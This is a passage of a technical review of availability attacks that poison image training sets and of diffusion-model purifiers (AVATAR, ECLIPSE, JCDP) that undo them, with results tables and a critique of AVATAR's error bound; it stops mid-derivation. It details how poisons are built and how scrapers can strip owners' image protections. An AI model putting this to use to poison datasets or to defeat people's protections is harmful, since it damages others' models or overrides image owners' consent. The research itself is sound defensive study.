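# Purifying poisoned training data with generative models: how much accuracy it restores, what it needs and where it fails

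## How availability attacks spoil training data and how recovery is measured

An availability attack alters a collection of training images so that a model trained on them fails on ordinary images. The attacker makes a small change to each picture, usually too small for a person to notice, and leaves every label correct, so a photograph of a horse still looks like a horse and is still labelled "horse". A neural network trained on fifty thousand such pictures will classify them almost perfectly but do little better than guess on clean ones. The change is conventionally called an "attack" whether it is made by a saboteur or by a photographer or social media company trying to stop strangers from training on pictures that have to appear in public. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave pictures protected in this way their usual name.

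Purification is an attempt to undo the damage before training. A defender passes the altered images once through a generative model, a network that has learned what images of a certain kind look like, and then trains an ordinary classifier on the output. The defender hopes that the generative model will reproduce the subject of each image, such as a horse, but not the alteration.

Most of the experiments use the same few datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. For larger images, researchers use 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The classifier is most often ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. When trained on clean images, it reaches about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for random guessing.

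### The attack as a two-level problem

Write $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its label, $\delta_i$ for the change that the attacker adds, and $f(x;\theta)$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the classifier's answers get worse. In the form that Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, and most later authors use, the attacker's problem is

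$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta^*(\delta)),y\big)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

The part after "where" describes training, which finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that best fit the poisoned set. The part before it describes the attack, which chooses changes no larger than the bound $\varepsilon$ to make the trained model do as badly as possible on clean images from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Training goes smoothly even though the resulting model performs poorly on clean images.

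Nobody can calculate exactly which changes to the training images would most damage a deep network. As Fowl and colleagues explain, improving the changes by even one step would require tracing their effect back through the entire training run. Attackers therefore solve easier problems instead. One method adjusts the images to lower a network's loss and another adjusts them to raise it, and both make good attacks.

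An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy on clean images in general, normally by altering the whole training set. A backdoor attack instead causes errors when a chosen trigger pattern appears in the image, and targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen test images. Both leave accuracy on other images largely unchanged.

### Shortcuts

Attacks that use opposite methods seem to succeed for the same reason: they create shortcuts, which are features far easier to learn than the objects in the images. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined the perturbations alone, without the images. Each perturbation was given the label of its image, and a linear classifier, about the simplest kind there is, was fitted to them. It reached 100% training accuracy on the perturbations of three quite different attacks and 91.5% on those of a fourth. The same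 kind of classifier reached 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations of a class evidently share a shortcut. Once a network has learned it, the training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to teach the network the objects themselves. Shortcuts also occur by accident, as when a network recognises cows by the grass they stand on.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest deliberate example. For each class, the method chooses one position and one colour, and sets the pixel at that position to that colour in every training image of the class. A ResNet-18 that scores 94.01% after clean training scores 15.56% after training on these images. To find out what the network had learned, Wu and colleagues moved each perturbation onto a different image and kept the perturbation's original label. A network trained on clean images scored 9.82%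 on this shuffled set, which is about chance, because the pictures no longer matched the labels. The network trained on one-pixel images scored 72.43%, which shows that it was classifying largely by the pixel.

In the same experiment, the network trained on clean images classified 99.52% of the one-pixel images correctly. The images therefore still contained the information needed to recognize a horse, and a purifier only has to remove the altered pixel.

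Whether a change to an image is tied to its label matters more than the size of the change. Fowl and colleagues found that random noise drawn separately for each image, within the usual limit, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy only from 94.56% to 90.52%. When every image in a class receives the same random noise, accuracy drops to around 10%, according to earlier work cited in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022).

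Adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to make an already trained network misclassify them, fit the shortcut account less neatly. Training on them reduced the accuracy of Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to the changes planting real features of a wrong class, which makes training on these images resemble training on mislabelled ones. When they relabelled each image with the class that the crafting network assigned to it, models trained on the result did almost as well as models trained on clean data. Removing these features is a different problem for a purifier from removing a stray pixel, because networks use the same features to recognise ordinary images.

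Availability attacks generally do severe and fairly uniform damage. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested nine of them on CIFAR-10 in *BridgePure*, using the same training recipe each time. The attacks cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.01% to between 9.51% and 23.79%.

### The attacks, sorted for a purifier

Six of the ten attacks that recur in the purification literature rely on optimisation against a network.

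- EM, the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues, alternates between training a network for a few steps and adjusting the noise to lower that network's loss, until the images have almost nothing left to teach.
- REM, from Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, runs the same procedure against a network that is itself training on worst-case perturbations, and so survives a defence that defeats EM.
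- TAP is the targeted version of the adversarial poisoning just described: it pushes every image of one class towards a fixed wrong class, hens towards ostriches for instance.
- SEP, from Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Protection*, makes the same push with the combined gradients of snapshots saved during a single training run.
- NTGA approximates the two-level problem with neural tangent kernels, a mathematical stand-in for the training of a network. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, consider it the first clean-label attack of its kind to work without knowledge of the victim's model, and find that several later attacks outperform it.
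- UC ties its noise to clusters of similar images instead of class labels, because, as *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) observes, a scraper may well label the pictures differently.

The other four need no network at all.

- LSP is the synthetic noise with which Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested their own explanation: they scatter random points around one corner of a hypercube per class and stretch each coordinate into a small square patch of colour.
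- AR fills the image with noise in which each value is a fixed linear combination of its neighbours, and each class has its own coefficients.
- OPS is the one-pixel shortcut.
- CUDA blurs every image with a filter that belongs to its class. A model trained on such images scored 99.91% on test images blurred in the same way, according to *CUDA* (2023), and failed on unblurred ones.

| Attack | Bound | Within a class | Form of the change | Optimised against a network |
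|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | L-infinity, 8/255 | differs per image, or one pattern for all | noise over the whole image | yes |
| REM | L-infinity, 8/255 | differs per image | noise over the whole image | yes |
| NTGA | L-infinity, 8/255 | differs per image | noise over the whole image | yes |
| TAP, SEP | L-infinity, 8/255 | differs per image | fine-grained noise | yes |
| UC | L-infinity, 16/255 | follows clusters, not classes | noise over the whole image | yes |
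| LSP | L2, about 1.0 to 1.3 | varies around one class template | smooth coloured blocks | no |
| AR | L2, 1.0 | differs per image, one rule per class | fine-grained noise | no |
| OPS | L0, one pixel | identical | a single pixel | no |
| CUDA | none | same filter | blur | no |

The type of bound determines how an attacker may distribute changes across an image. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. An L2 bound limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker can spread that change evenly or concentrate it in a few places. An L0 bound limits the number of altered pixels but not how much each one changes, which is why OPS can use an extreme colour. On CIFAR-10, the two common limits allow changes of similar total size. Yu, Wang and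 colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, measured an L2 length of about 1.0 for LSP and AR and about 1.5 for the other perturbations they examined.

If every image in a class carries the same additive pattern, averaging the images reveals it, which makes it easier to remove. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore gave each image its own AR pattern. Each pattern starts from fresh random values, and only the rule that extends them is shared within the class. The survey of 187 works by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, lists both AR and LSP as class-wise. Images in a class do share the method for generating the noise, but each image's noise is different.

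Most diffusion purifiers start by adding random noise to the image, and how quickly that noise drowns out a perturbation depends on the perturbation's texture. *ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added up to fifty rounds of noise to eight kinds of perturbation and found that fine-grained ones disappeared sooner than smooth ones. A purifier strong enough to remove smooth perturbations will therefore blur images that needed less noise.

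The last column matters mostly because it affects how much computation an attack takes. On one server, Yu, Zhang and colleagues needed about 3,500 seconds to make EM noise for CIFAR-10 and less than three seconds to make LSP noise. An attacker who needs neither a GPU nor a copy of the dataset can poison a very large collection.

### Purification and its rivals

Some defences leave the images alone and change the training instead. The best known is adversarial training, which at every step finds the small perturbation of each image that hurts the network most and trains on the perturbed image. The network learns to ignore small patterns, including shortcuts. When Fu and colleagues enlarged the perturbations used in this training, the attacks EM, NTGA and TAP gradually lost their effect, while REM kept much of its own. Adversarial training is slow, and it lowers accuracy even on clean data.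 It also doesn't help against OPS, which changes a single pixel by far more than the training perturbations do. Wang, Lu and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 stayed at 9.60% accuracy against OPS. Another option is strong augmentation, which blanks out parts of the training images or blends two of them together. It defeats simple class-wise noise, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that AR largely resists it.

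Simple compression alters the images before training. JPEG compression discards fine detail, greyscale conversion removes colour, and bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to a coarser scale. Yu, Wang and colleagues classify this as purification, which it is by a strict definition. These operations don't use any model of what pictures look like, so each works against some attacks and not others. In Yu, Wang and colleagues' tests, greyscale brought a classifier trained on LSP images to 73.63% accuracy, but one trained on AR images to only 36.18%. Someone who knows the attack can choose a suitable operation. For CUDA, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, sharpened the blurred images and filtered their frequencies, and got substantially better accuracy than adversarial training gives. Someone who doesn't know the attack can't choose this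 way, and a generative purifier is attractive mainly because it might make the choice unnecessary. It also produces a cleaned dataset on which anyone can train any model in the ordinary way.

### Three numbers

Restored accuracy is how accurately a classifier trained on the purified set classifies clean test images. The clean ceiling is the accuracy the same classifier reaches when trained the same way on the original, unpoisoned images. The clean-data penalty is the accuracy lost by purifying images that were never poisoned. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that earlier work neglected this penalty. Their argument is a good one, because people can seldom tell whether a set is poisoned and so will often purify clean data.

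In CIFAR-10 tests by Yu, Wang and colleagues, a model trained on clean, uncompressed images reaches 94.57% accuracy. Compressing an EM-poisoned training set with JPEG restores accuracy to 85.61%, about nine points lower. Compressing the clean set the same way gives 85.47%, a loss of 9.10 points. That loss accounts for the entire gap, so the compression removed the shortcut created by the poison but damaged the images.

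Restored accuracies from different papers should be compared with care because the ceilings differ. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ceilings range only from 94.01% to 94.95% across the papers above. On 100-class ImageNet subsets, the ceiling is 66.18% for Wang, Lu and colleagues and 79.7% for Yu, Zhang and colleagues, so a restored accuracy of 66% would be almost full recovery in the first paper but a loss of nearly 14 points in the second. It is safer to compare how far each result falls below its own paper's ceiling.

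### Who purifies, and with what

Purification has two kinds of user, and the method is the same for both. The first is the victim of sabotage, such as a firm that trains on pictures from the web and has collected some that an adversary prepared. The victim has the training set but does not know which attack poisoned it, or whether any did. Wang, Hu and colleagues assume the victim also has a small private set of clean images of the same kind, less than 5% of the size of the training set. They reasonably object to purifiers that require the whole clean training set, since a victim who had it could train on it directly.

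The second is the scraper, who wants to train on images that their owner altered to prevent it. The scraper knows that the images are protected and may know which tool was used. Wang, Lu and colleagues assume that the scraper has a large protected collection, a few unprotected images from the same source and access to the protection tool, which is often a public service. The unprotected images might be photographs from before the owner began protecting them, or pictures that other people took at the same party. Running them through the tool produces leaked pairs, the same picture before and after protection. A victim of sabotage would rarely have such pairs. The scraper also has more time, because the owner must choose the protection by the day of publication and, as Huang and colleagues note, cannot change it afterwards.

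An owner who controls only some of the pictures in a dataset can still protect those. Yu, Zhang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset, and the trained model recognised those 50 only 13.6% of the time, against more than 80% for the rest. The unaltered images remain as useful as before. In a further test, they poisoned 90% of CIFAR-10 and trained a model on only the 5,000 clean images, which gave 82.6% accuracy. Adding the EM-poisoned images raised this to only 85.2%. A purifier that needs clean images of its own has to beat the accuracy its user could get by training on those images directly, so 82.6% is a fair baseline here.

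## Adding noise and denoising with a pretrained diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images. Researchers train it by adding varying amounts of Gaussian noise to real images and adjusting the network until it predicts that noise well. It can then generate a new image resembling its training images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Purification uses only the end of this process. It adds a moderate amount of noise to a poisoned image, then runs the network to remove the noise. Because the network learned from ordinary images, it should remove the attacker's pattern as well.

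### From test images to training sets

The procedure began as a defence for classifiers that had already been trained. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations from images before the classifier labels them. The image-editing tool SDEdit already used a similar routine of noising and denoising, and Yoon and colleagues (2021) had cleaned adversarial images with a related network but without that routine. Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time as DiffPure, according to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023).

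Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew about the defence and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. They also varied the noising depth $t^*$, the number of noise steps before denoising starts. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the depth grew. Accuracy under attack rose at first, because more noise hid more of the perturbation, and then fell, because the noise also hid the subject of the image. The best depth was between 7.5% and 15% of the full schedule, depending on the attack.

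The DiffPure paper reports two weaknesses. The method is slow, which matters little to someone who cleans a training set once. It also handles colour changes badly, which matters more here because attacks such as LSP consist of coloured blocks.

When a diffusion model cleans a test image, the classifier is already fixed, so a faint remnant of the perturbation is harmless unless it still pushes the image into the wrong class. Remnants in a training set can do more harm, because a network can learn any that correlate with the label, and CIFAR-10 gives it 5,000 images per class to learn them from. But training data has the advantage that people who perturb their photographs can't adjust the perturbation after publication, whereas an attacker at test time can probe the whole defence and adapt. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes a successful way of doing this against diffusion-based purifiers.

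### AVATAR, step by step

*The Devil's Advocate* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2023) introduced AVATAR, which uses the DiffPure procedure against availability attacks. AVATAR needs the poisoned training set and a pretrained diffusion model.

The diffusion model comes with a fixed schedule for adding noise. At step $t$ the schedule shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise $\epsilon_t$:

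$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t .$$

In the standard linear schedule, $\beta_t$ climbs from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, and by the last step almost nothing of the image remains. Nobody has to carry out the steps one by one, because many small doses of Gaussian noise add up to one large dose. If $\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors $(1-\beta_s)$ up to step $t$, a single formula takes the poisoned image $\tilde x$ straight to the chosen depth:

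$$\bar x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\;\tilde x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon .$$

Dolatabadi and colleagues use $t^*=100$ for CIFAR-10. From there the diffusion model works backwards, one step at a time:

$$\bar x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(\bar x_t+\beta_t\,s_\phi(\bar x_t,t)\Big)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t .$$

The network's output $s_\phi$ estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable as a noisy version of a real picture. Apart from a scaling factor, it is the network's estimate of the noise with the sign reversed. Each step therefore removes a small part of the estimated noise, undoes the shrinking and adds some fresh noise. The fresh noise makes the result a random sample from the plausible originals rather than their average, which would be blurry. A hundred steps take about a hundred runs of the network per image, or about five million for the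 CIFAR-10 training set.

Each cleaned image keeps its original label, and ordinary training follows. The data needs cleaning only once for all later models, whereas adversarial training has to be repeated for each one.

### Why noise alone leaves the shortcut in place

The denoiser seems to do more than clean up the added noise, although on CIFAR-10 the noise alone is enough to hide the perturbation from the eye. Diffusion models usually scale colour values from -1 to 1, so a perturbation of up to 8/255 becomes at most 0.063. At $t^*=100$ on the linear schedule, $\alpha_{t^*}$ is about 0.90, so the image is multiplied by about 0.95 and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. At each colour value, the noise is therefore typically about five times larger than the perturbation.

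A network can, however, combine all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. If the attacker changes every value by the full 0.063, the pattern has a total length of $0.063\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 3.5$, or 3.3 after shrinking. Random noise spreads evenly over all 3,072 directions, so its standard deviation along the direction of the pattern is still 0.32. The pattern is therefore about ten standard deviations long. Anyone who knew the pattern could tell from a single noisy image whether it was there, unless clean images also varied a great deal along the same direction.

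A classifier can learn the pattern without knowing it in advance. If every image in a class carries the same pattern, averaging the 5,000 images reduces the noise to about 0.0045 per value, and the pattern is clear at every value. Reducing the pattern to one standard deviation of the averaged noise would take about 500 noising steps, which would leave the picture itself at only 28% of its strength.

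Adding noise without a denoiser restored little accuracy in most cases. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with light Gaussian noise added (standard deviation 0.05). Accuracy rose from 17.58% to 20.43% for EM, from 24.48% to 27.11% for LSP and from 9.01% to 11.93% for SEP. For TAP it rose from 26.16% to 84.90%, so noise alone can counter some perturbations. The noise was much lighter than AVATAR's, but heavier noise would also have damaged the images more.

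The denoiser can remove a pattern even when the noise is too weak to hide it from a detector that knows the pattern, because the denoiser has no information about the pattern's direction. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of about 17.8. Adding the pattern raises this to about 18.1, an increase little larger than the ordinary variation from one draw of noise to the next. The denoiser has learned only what pictures look like, so it treats a fine-grained pattern as slightly more noise.

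A simplified case gives a rough idea of how much survives. If real images varied along some direction in a Gaussian way, with variance $v$, the best possible denoiser would keep a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha_{t^*}\,v}{\alpha_{t^*}\,v+1-\alpha_{t^*}}$$

of whatever the attacker had put along that direction. Take a fine checkerboard along which real images vary with a standard deviation of only 0.05. At $t^*=100$ about 2% of the attacker's pattern survives. Along a smoother direction, where real images vary with a standard deviation of 1, about 90% survives. Photographs aren't Gaussian, and a trained network is not the ideal denoiser of this formula. The tendency is still the one to expect: the purifier removes what real pictures rarely contain and keeps what they often do, such as a broad wash of colour.

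### The divergence theorem

Wang, Hu and colleagues, whose ECLIPSE trains its own diffusion model on a few clean images, offer a theoretical reason why noise should defeat any bounded poison. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the distributions of poisoned and clean images after noising to time $t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they coincide. The theorem is that noising never increases it:

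$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)}{\partial t}=-\frac{g(t)^2}{2}\int p_t\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\big\|^2dx\;\le\;0 ,$$

where $g(t)$ is the rate at which noise enters. Nie and colleagues had proved the same statement two years earlier for adversarial examples.

The theorem is correct but of limited use. It gives no rate, so users can't determine from it whether 100 steps are enough. In the worked example, the divergence has fallen as the theorem requires, but the pattern is still ten standard deviations out.

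The proof also uses nothing specific to poisons, including the bound on the perturbation. It needs smooth distributions that decay quickly, so the same result holds for clean photographs of horses and ships, which also grow more alike as noise is added until both are pure noise. Enough noise will remove any bounded perturbation along with the image, but purification requires the attacker's pattern to fade while the horse is still recognisable, and the theorem doesn't compare how quickly the two fade.

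### AVATAR's error bound

Dolatabadi and colleagues attempt something more useful, a guarantee on how far a purified image can be from the original. Let $x$ be the clean image, $\delta$ the perturbation, $d$ the number of colour values and $\bar x_0$ the purified image. Let $\Delta$ be the average squared distance between a clean image and the same image after noising and denoising, which is the damage that purification does when there is nothing to remove. Write $u$ for the depth multiplied by the schedule's noise rate at that depth, $t^*\beta_{t^*}$. For some constant $\mu>0$, they require that

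$$u\ \ge\ 2\ln\frac{4d+2\|\delta\|^2}{\mu\Delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad u\ \le\ \frac{\mu\Delta}{4d},$$

and they prove that in this case

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\bar x_0-x\|^2\big]\;\le\;2(\mu+1)\Delta .$$

They conclude that larger perturbations need more noise, and that an owner cannot have both an unspoiled picture and lasting protection.

The guarantee is empty because, whenever the theorem's conditions can hold, its error bound exceeds the largest possible squared distance between two images. For the allowed range of depths to contain any value, $\mu\Delta$ must be at least about $2.81d$ even with no perturbation, and a perturbation raises this threshold. The error bound is then more than $5.6d$. But two images with values between -1 and 1 differ by at most 2 at each value, so their squared distance is at most $4d$.

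A better choice of constants wouldn't rescue the argument. In the appendix, the proof first limits the squared distance between the purified poisoned image and the purified clean one to

$$\big(\|\delta\|^2+2d\big)\,e^{-u/2}+2d\,u .$$

With no noise this is slightly more than $2d$, and for small perturbations it grows as noise is added. The proof then doubles it, so it reaches $4d$ before the remaining term is included.

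For CIFAR-10 at $t^*=100$, the theorem's bound is always above 22,000, which is more than the largest possible squared distance of 12,288. The true error is far smaller. Dolatabadi and colleagues purified 1,000 clean images and measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a standard measure of pixel accuracy) of 22.52 decibels, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 69.

The claimed link between perturbation size and noise is also very weak in the formula. The perturbation enters as $2\|\delta\|^2$, which is at most about 24 on CIFAR-10, compared with $4d=12{,}288$, so removing it would hardly change the required depth. The theorem shows that this depth is sufficient but not that a smaller one would fail, so it could not prove protection impossible even if the bound were tight.

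When Dolatabadi and colleagues poisoned four classes of CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 4 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale, AVATAR recovered less accuracy as the perturbations grew.

DiffPure comes with a similar bound on the distance between purified and clean images, and the bound has a similar fault. It is smallest at $t^*=0$, where no purification is done and the bound equals the size of the perturbation. A purified image is in fact usually further from the original than the poisoned image was. The ratio of 22.52 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 19 on the 0–255 scale, while the attack changed each value by at most 8. Purification helps because the new errors have little to do with the label, which a bound on distance does not measure.

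### How much accuracy AVATAR restores

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested depths of 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps on CIFAR-10 instead of using a theoretical rule, with seven attacks and four kinds of classifier. Too few steps left the perturbations in place, and too many removed the content of the pictures. A depth of 100 worked well across all four classifiers.

For a diffusion model with a different schedule, they suggest choosing the depth at which $\alpha_t$ has the same value. On the cosine schedule, which adds noise more slowly at first, that is about 200 steps. Someone with a few clean images can instead purify them at increasing depths and stop before their signal-to-noise ratio drops below about 22 decibels.

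The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images, first after training on the poisoned set and then after training on the purified one. The ImageNet subset is the first 100 classes, and that experiment did not include AR.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (clean ceiling 94.50%) | CIFAR-100 (clean ceiling 75.01%) | ImageNet, 100 classes (clean ceiling 80.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 11.49 → 87.95 | 1.32 → 63.98 | 74.74 → 71.08 |
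| EM | 24.85 → 90.95 | 2.05 → 65.73 | 1.78 → 72.84 |
| TAP | 7.86 → 90.71 | 14.10 → 64.99 | 9.14 → 76.52 |
| REM | 20.50 → 88.49 | 10.88 → 64.88 | 13.28 → 39.79 |
| LSP | 10.82 → 85.69 | 1.39 → 58.52 | 43.48 → 59.85 |
| AR | 12.09 → 91.57 | 2.15 → 64.54 | – |

On CIFAR-10, training on the purified sets gives accuracy 3 to 9 points below the ceiling. Training on purified clean images gives 90.16%, so the shortfall for EM, TAP and AR is about what purification causes even without poison, and there is little sign that any poison survives. LSP, which adds smooth coloured blocks, leaves the largest gap. The bottom of the ranking is the same on CIFAR-100, but the gaps are much wider, from 9 points for EM to more than 16 for LSP.

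On ImageNet, AVATAR restores accuracy to within 4 points of the ceiling against TAP and within 8 against EM. Against REM it reaches only 39.79%, about half the ceiling, and no more than 48.20% with the other three classifiers. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe AVATAR as the first defence to combat REM successfully. Their CIFAR results support this claim, but their ImageNet results don't, and they don't explain the difference.

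Image size may contribute. At the noise level of the worked example, a full-strength pattern spread over a 224×224 image would stand out from the noise by about 72 standard deviations, compared with ten on CIFAR-10. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because AVATAR removed most of the effect of EM and TAP, which were applied to images of the same size.

Purification can lower accuracy when an attack has failed, and a user may not know that it has. The NTGA attack on ImageNet failed. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran short of GPU memory and had to generate the perturbations with a simpler stand-in network, and the classifier reached 74.74% accuracy without any defence. Purification lowered this by almost 4 points. The LSP attack also largely failed against a VGG-16 classifier, which reached 72.10% without a defence and 67.22% after purification with AVATAR.

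AVATAR is more consistent than simpler defences on CIFAR-10. Its lowest accuracy across seven attacks was 85.69%. JPEG compression scored 5 to 17 points lower than AVATAR on every attack. Greyscale conversion beat AVATAR against EM, at 92.09% to 90.95%, but reached only 9.57% against TAP. In most cases AVATAR also matched or beat adversarial training.

The training curves also suggest that purification removed the shortcuts. A network trained on poisoned data sometimes learns a fair amount about the real objects before it starts relying on the shortcut, so stopping early can help. Against TAP, the best accuracy during training was 67.13%, but the final accuracy was 7.86%. After purification, the final accuracy was within 0.3 points of the best for every attack.

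### Where the diffusion model learned its pictures

All the CIFAR-10 figures so far have a serious qualification, because they rely on a public diffusion model trained on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 training images, the clean versions of the images that AVATAR was cleaning. For CIFAR-100, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model on that dataset's own images.

Neither a victim nor a scraper has this data, and Wang, Hu and colleagues object to AVATAR and other purifiers for this reason. In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 a "cheating" baseline when CIFAR-10 is also the dataset under attack. The main results are best read as an upper limit on what this kind of denoising can do.

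The diffusion model might be reproducing clean pictures it memorised in training. To test this, Dolatabadi and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, into separate parts, then trained the diffusion model on one part and poisoned the other. The classifier's error rate was about the same as when the two sets overlapped. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain the result, although the model was still trained on clean images from the same dataset as the poisoned ones.

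They then purified poisoned CIFAR-10 with diffusion models trained on other images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images.

| Training data of the diffusion model | EM | TAP | REM | LSP | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.95 | 90.71 | 88.49 | 85.69 | 91.57 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 32 pixels | 90.17 | 89.02 | 88.26 | 82.97 | 90.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.81 | 86.55 | 85.84 | 79.52 | 88.59 |
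| Ten ImageNet classes resembling CIFAR-10 | 83.78 | 82.71 | 82.83 | 75.91 | 84.88 |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned with TAP | 64.03 | 35.09 | 60.16 | 74.96 | 60.36 |

The ImageNet row matters most in practice because that model is also public, was not trained on any CIFAR images, and lowers accuracy by less than 3 points on any attack. Its worst score, 82.97%, is slightly above the 82.6% that Yu, Zhang and colleagues got by training on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images alone, and it requires no clean CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, the ImageNet model did better than the model trained on CIFAR-100 against five of six attacks. The objection that AVATAR presupposes the clean training set therefore applies to its headline figures but not to the method, at least where a large public model covers similar images.

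Broad, thorough training seems to matter more for a purifier than training on similar subjects. The purifier trained on ten ImageNet classes chosen to match those of CIFAR-10, with airliners for aeroplanes and zebras for horses, did worse than the one trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. Ten ImageNet classes hold at most 13,000 images, which is little for training a diffusion model.

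In the last row, the diffusion model itself was trained on poisoned pictures. It still helps against most attacks, but it is weakest against TAP, the attack in its own training data. This is expected, because the model has learned the TAP pattern as part of a normal picture. Dolatabadi and colleagues think this case is too extreme to worry about, because an attacker would have to perturb nearly everything on the web.

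Bhat and colleagues take the same precaution against overlap in their two purifiers, a diffusion model and an energy-based model. The energy-based model scores how natural an image looks and changes the image in small noisy steps to improve that score. They designed both purifiers mainly for backdoors and targeted poisoning, and tested them on one availability attack, NTGA on CIFAR-10. When trained on ImageNet images, the energy-based purifier restored accuracy to 85.22% and the diffusion purifier to 83.48%, somewhat below the 86.41% AVATAR reached with its own ImageNet model.

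Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested purification in the situation that protection tools are meant for. They took WebFace, a set of photographs of 10,572 people, and perturbed the pictures of 50 of them by up to 16/255. The purifier was a public diffusion model trained on another set of faces, CelebA-HQ, whose images are more than twice as wide, so they enlarged the photographs for cleaning and shrank them afterwards. Only 8 of the 50 people appeared in both sets, and leaving them out made no major difference.

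After purification, the face recogniser again identified the protected people when the perturbation was EM, TAP or REM, but not when it was LSP. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the mismatch in faces and image sizes may partly explain the LSP result, and add that the LSP blocks are visible enough to spoil the photographs for their owners. The experiment did not test whether owners would accept visible blocks in return for protection.

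## Diffusion purifiers that need fewer clean images

AVATAR's best results depend on a diffusion model trained on the clean training set, and anyone who has that set doesn't need a purifier. A large public model avoids this problem only if it was trained on images similar to the poisoned ones. Someone with more unusual images may still have a modest number of similar clean ones, and two later methods build a purifier from those. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used 10,000 clean images to purify CIFAR-10 with joint-conditional diffusion purification (JCDP). Wang, Hu and colleagues used 2,000 in ECLIPSE.

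Neither method needs labels for its clean images. Labeled clean images could be used to train a classifier directly, and 5,000 of them are enough to reach 82.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without a purifier.

### How JCDP works

Owners can alter only their own pictures, so someone who scrapes protected portraits can still collect unprotected portraits of other people. JCDP learns from these what a normal picture looks like. Ten thousand images are few for training a diffusion model, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tune one, which means they continue training a model that has already trained on other unprotected pictures.

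The purification follows AVATAR's routine of noising and denoising, with two changes. The first is to run the routine several times at a small noising depth, because a single deep pass destroys too much of the picture and a single shallow pass leaves too much of the poison. In preliminary experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that several shallow passes work better than one deep pass.

The simplified Gaussian case from the previous section gives a reason why repeating short passes can help. One pass of 100 steps on the linear schedule keeps about 2% of a fine checkerboard pattern and 90% of a smooth pattern. Two passes of 50 steps also run the network 100 times, but keep about 0.6% of the checkerboard and 94% of the smooth pattern. They therefore remove more of a fine-grained poison and less of the picture. They also remove less of a smooth poison, such as the coloured blocks of LSP, so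 on this reasoning repetition should help little there.

The second change is guidance. In an ordinary denoising step, the model computes a mean $\mu_t$ for the next, slightly cleaner image and draws that image from a Gaussian distribution with this mean and variance $\sigma_t^2$. JCDP moves the mean a little towards the poisoned image before drawing. Let $\bar x_t$ be the partly denoised image at step $t$, and $\tilde x_t$ the poisoned image with the amount of noise that belongs to step $t$, so that the two are comparable. Then

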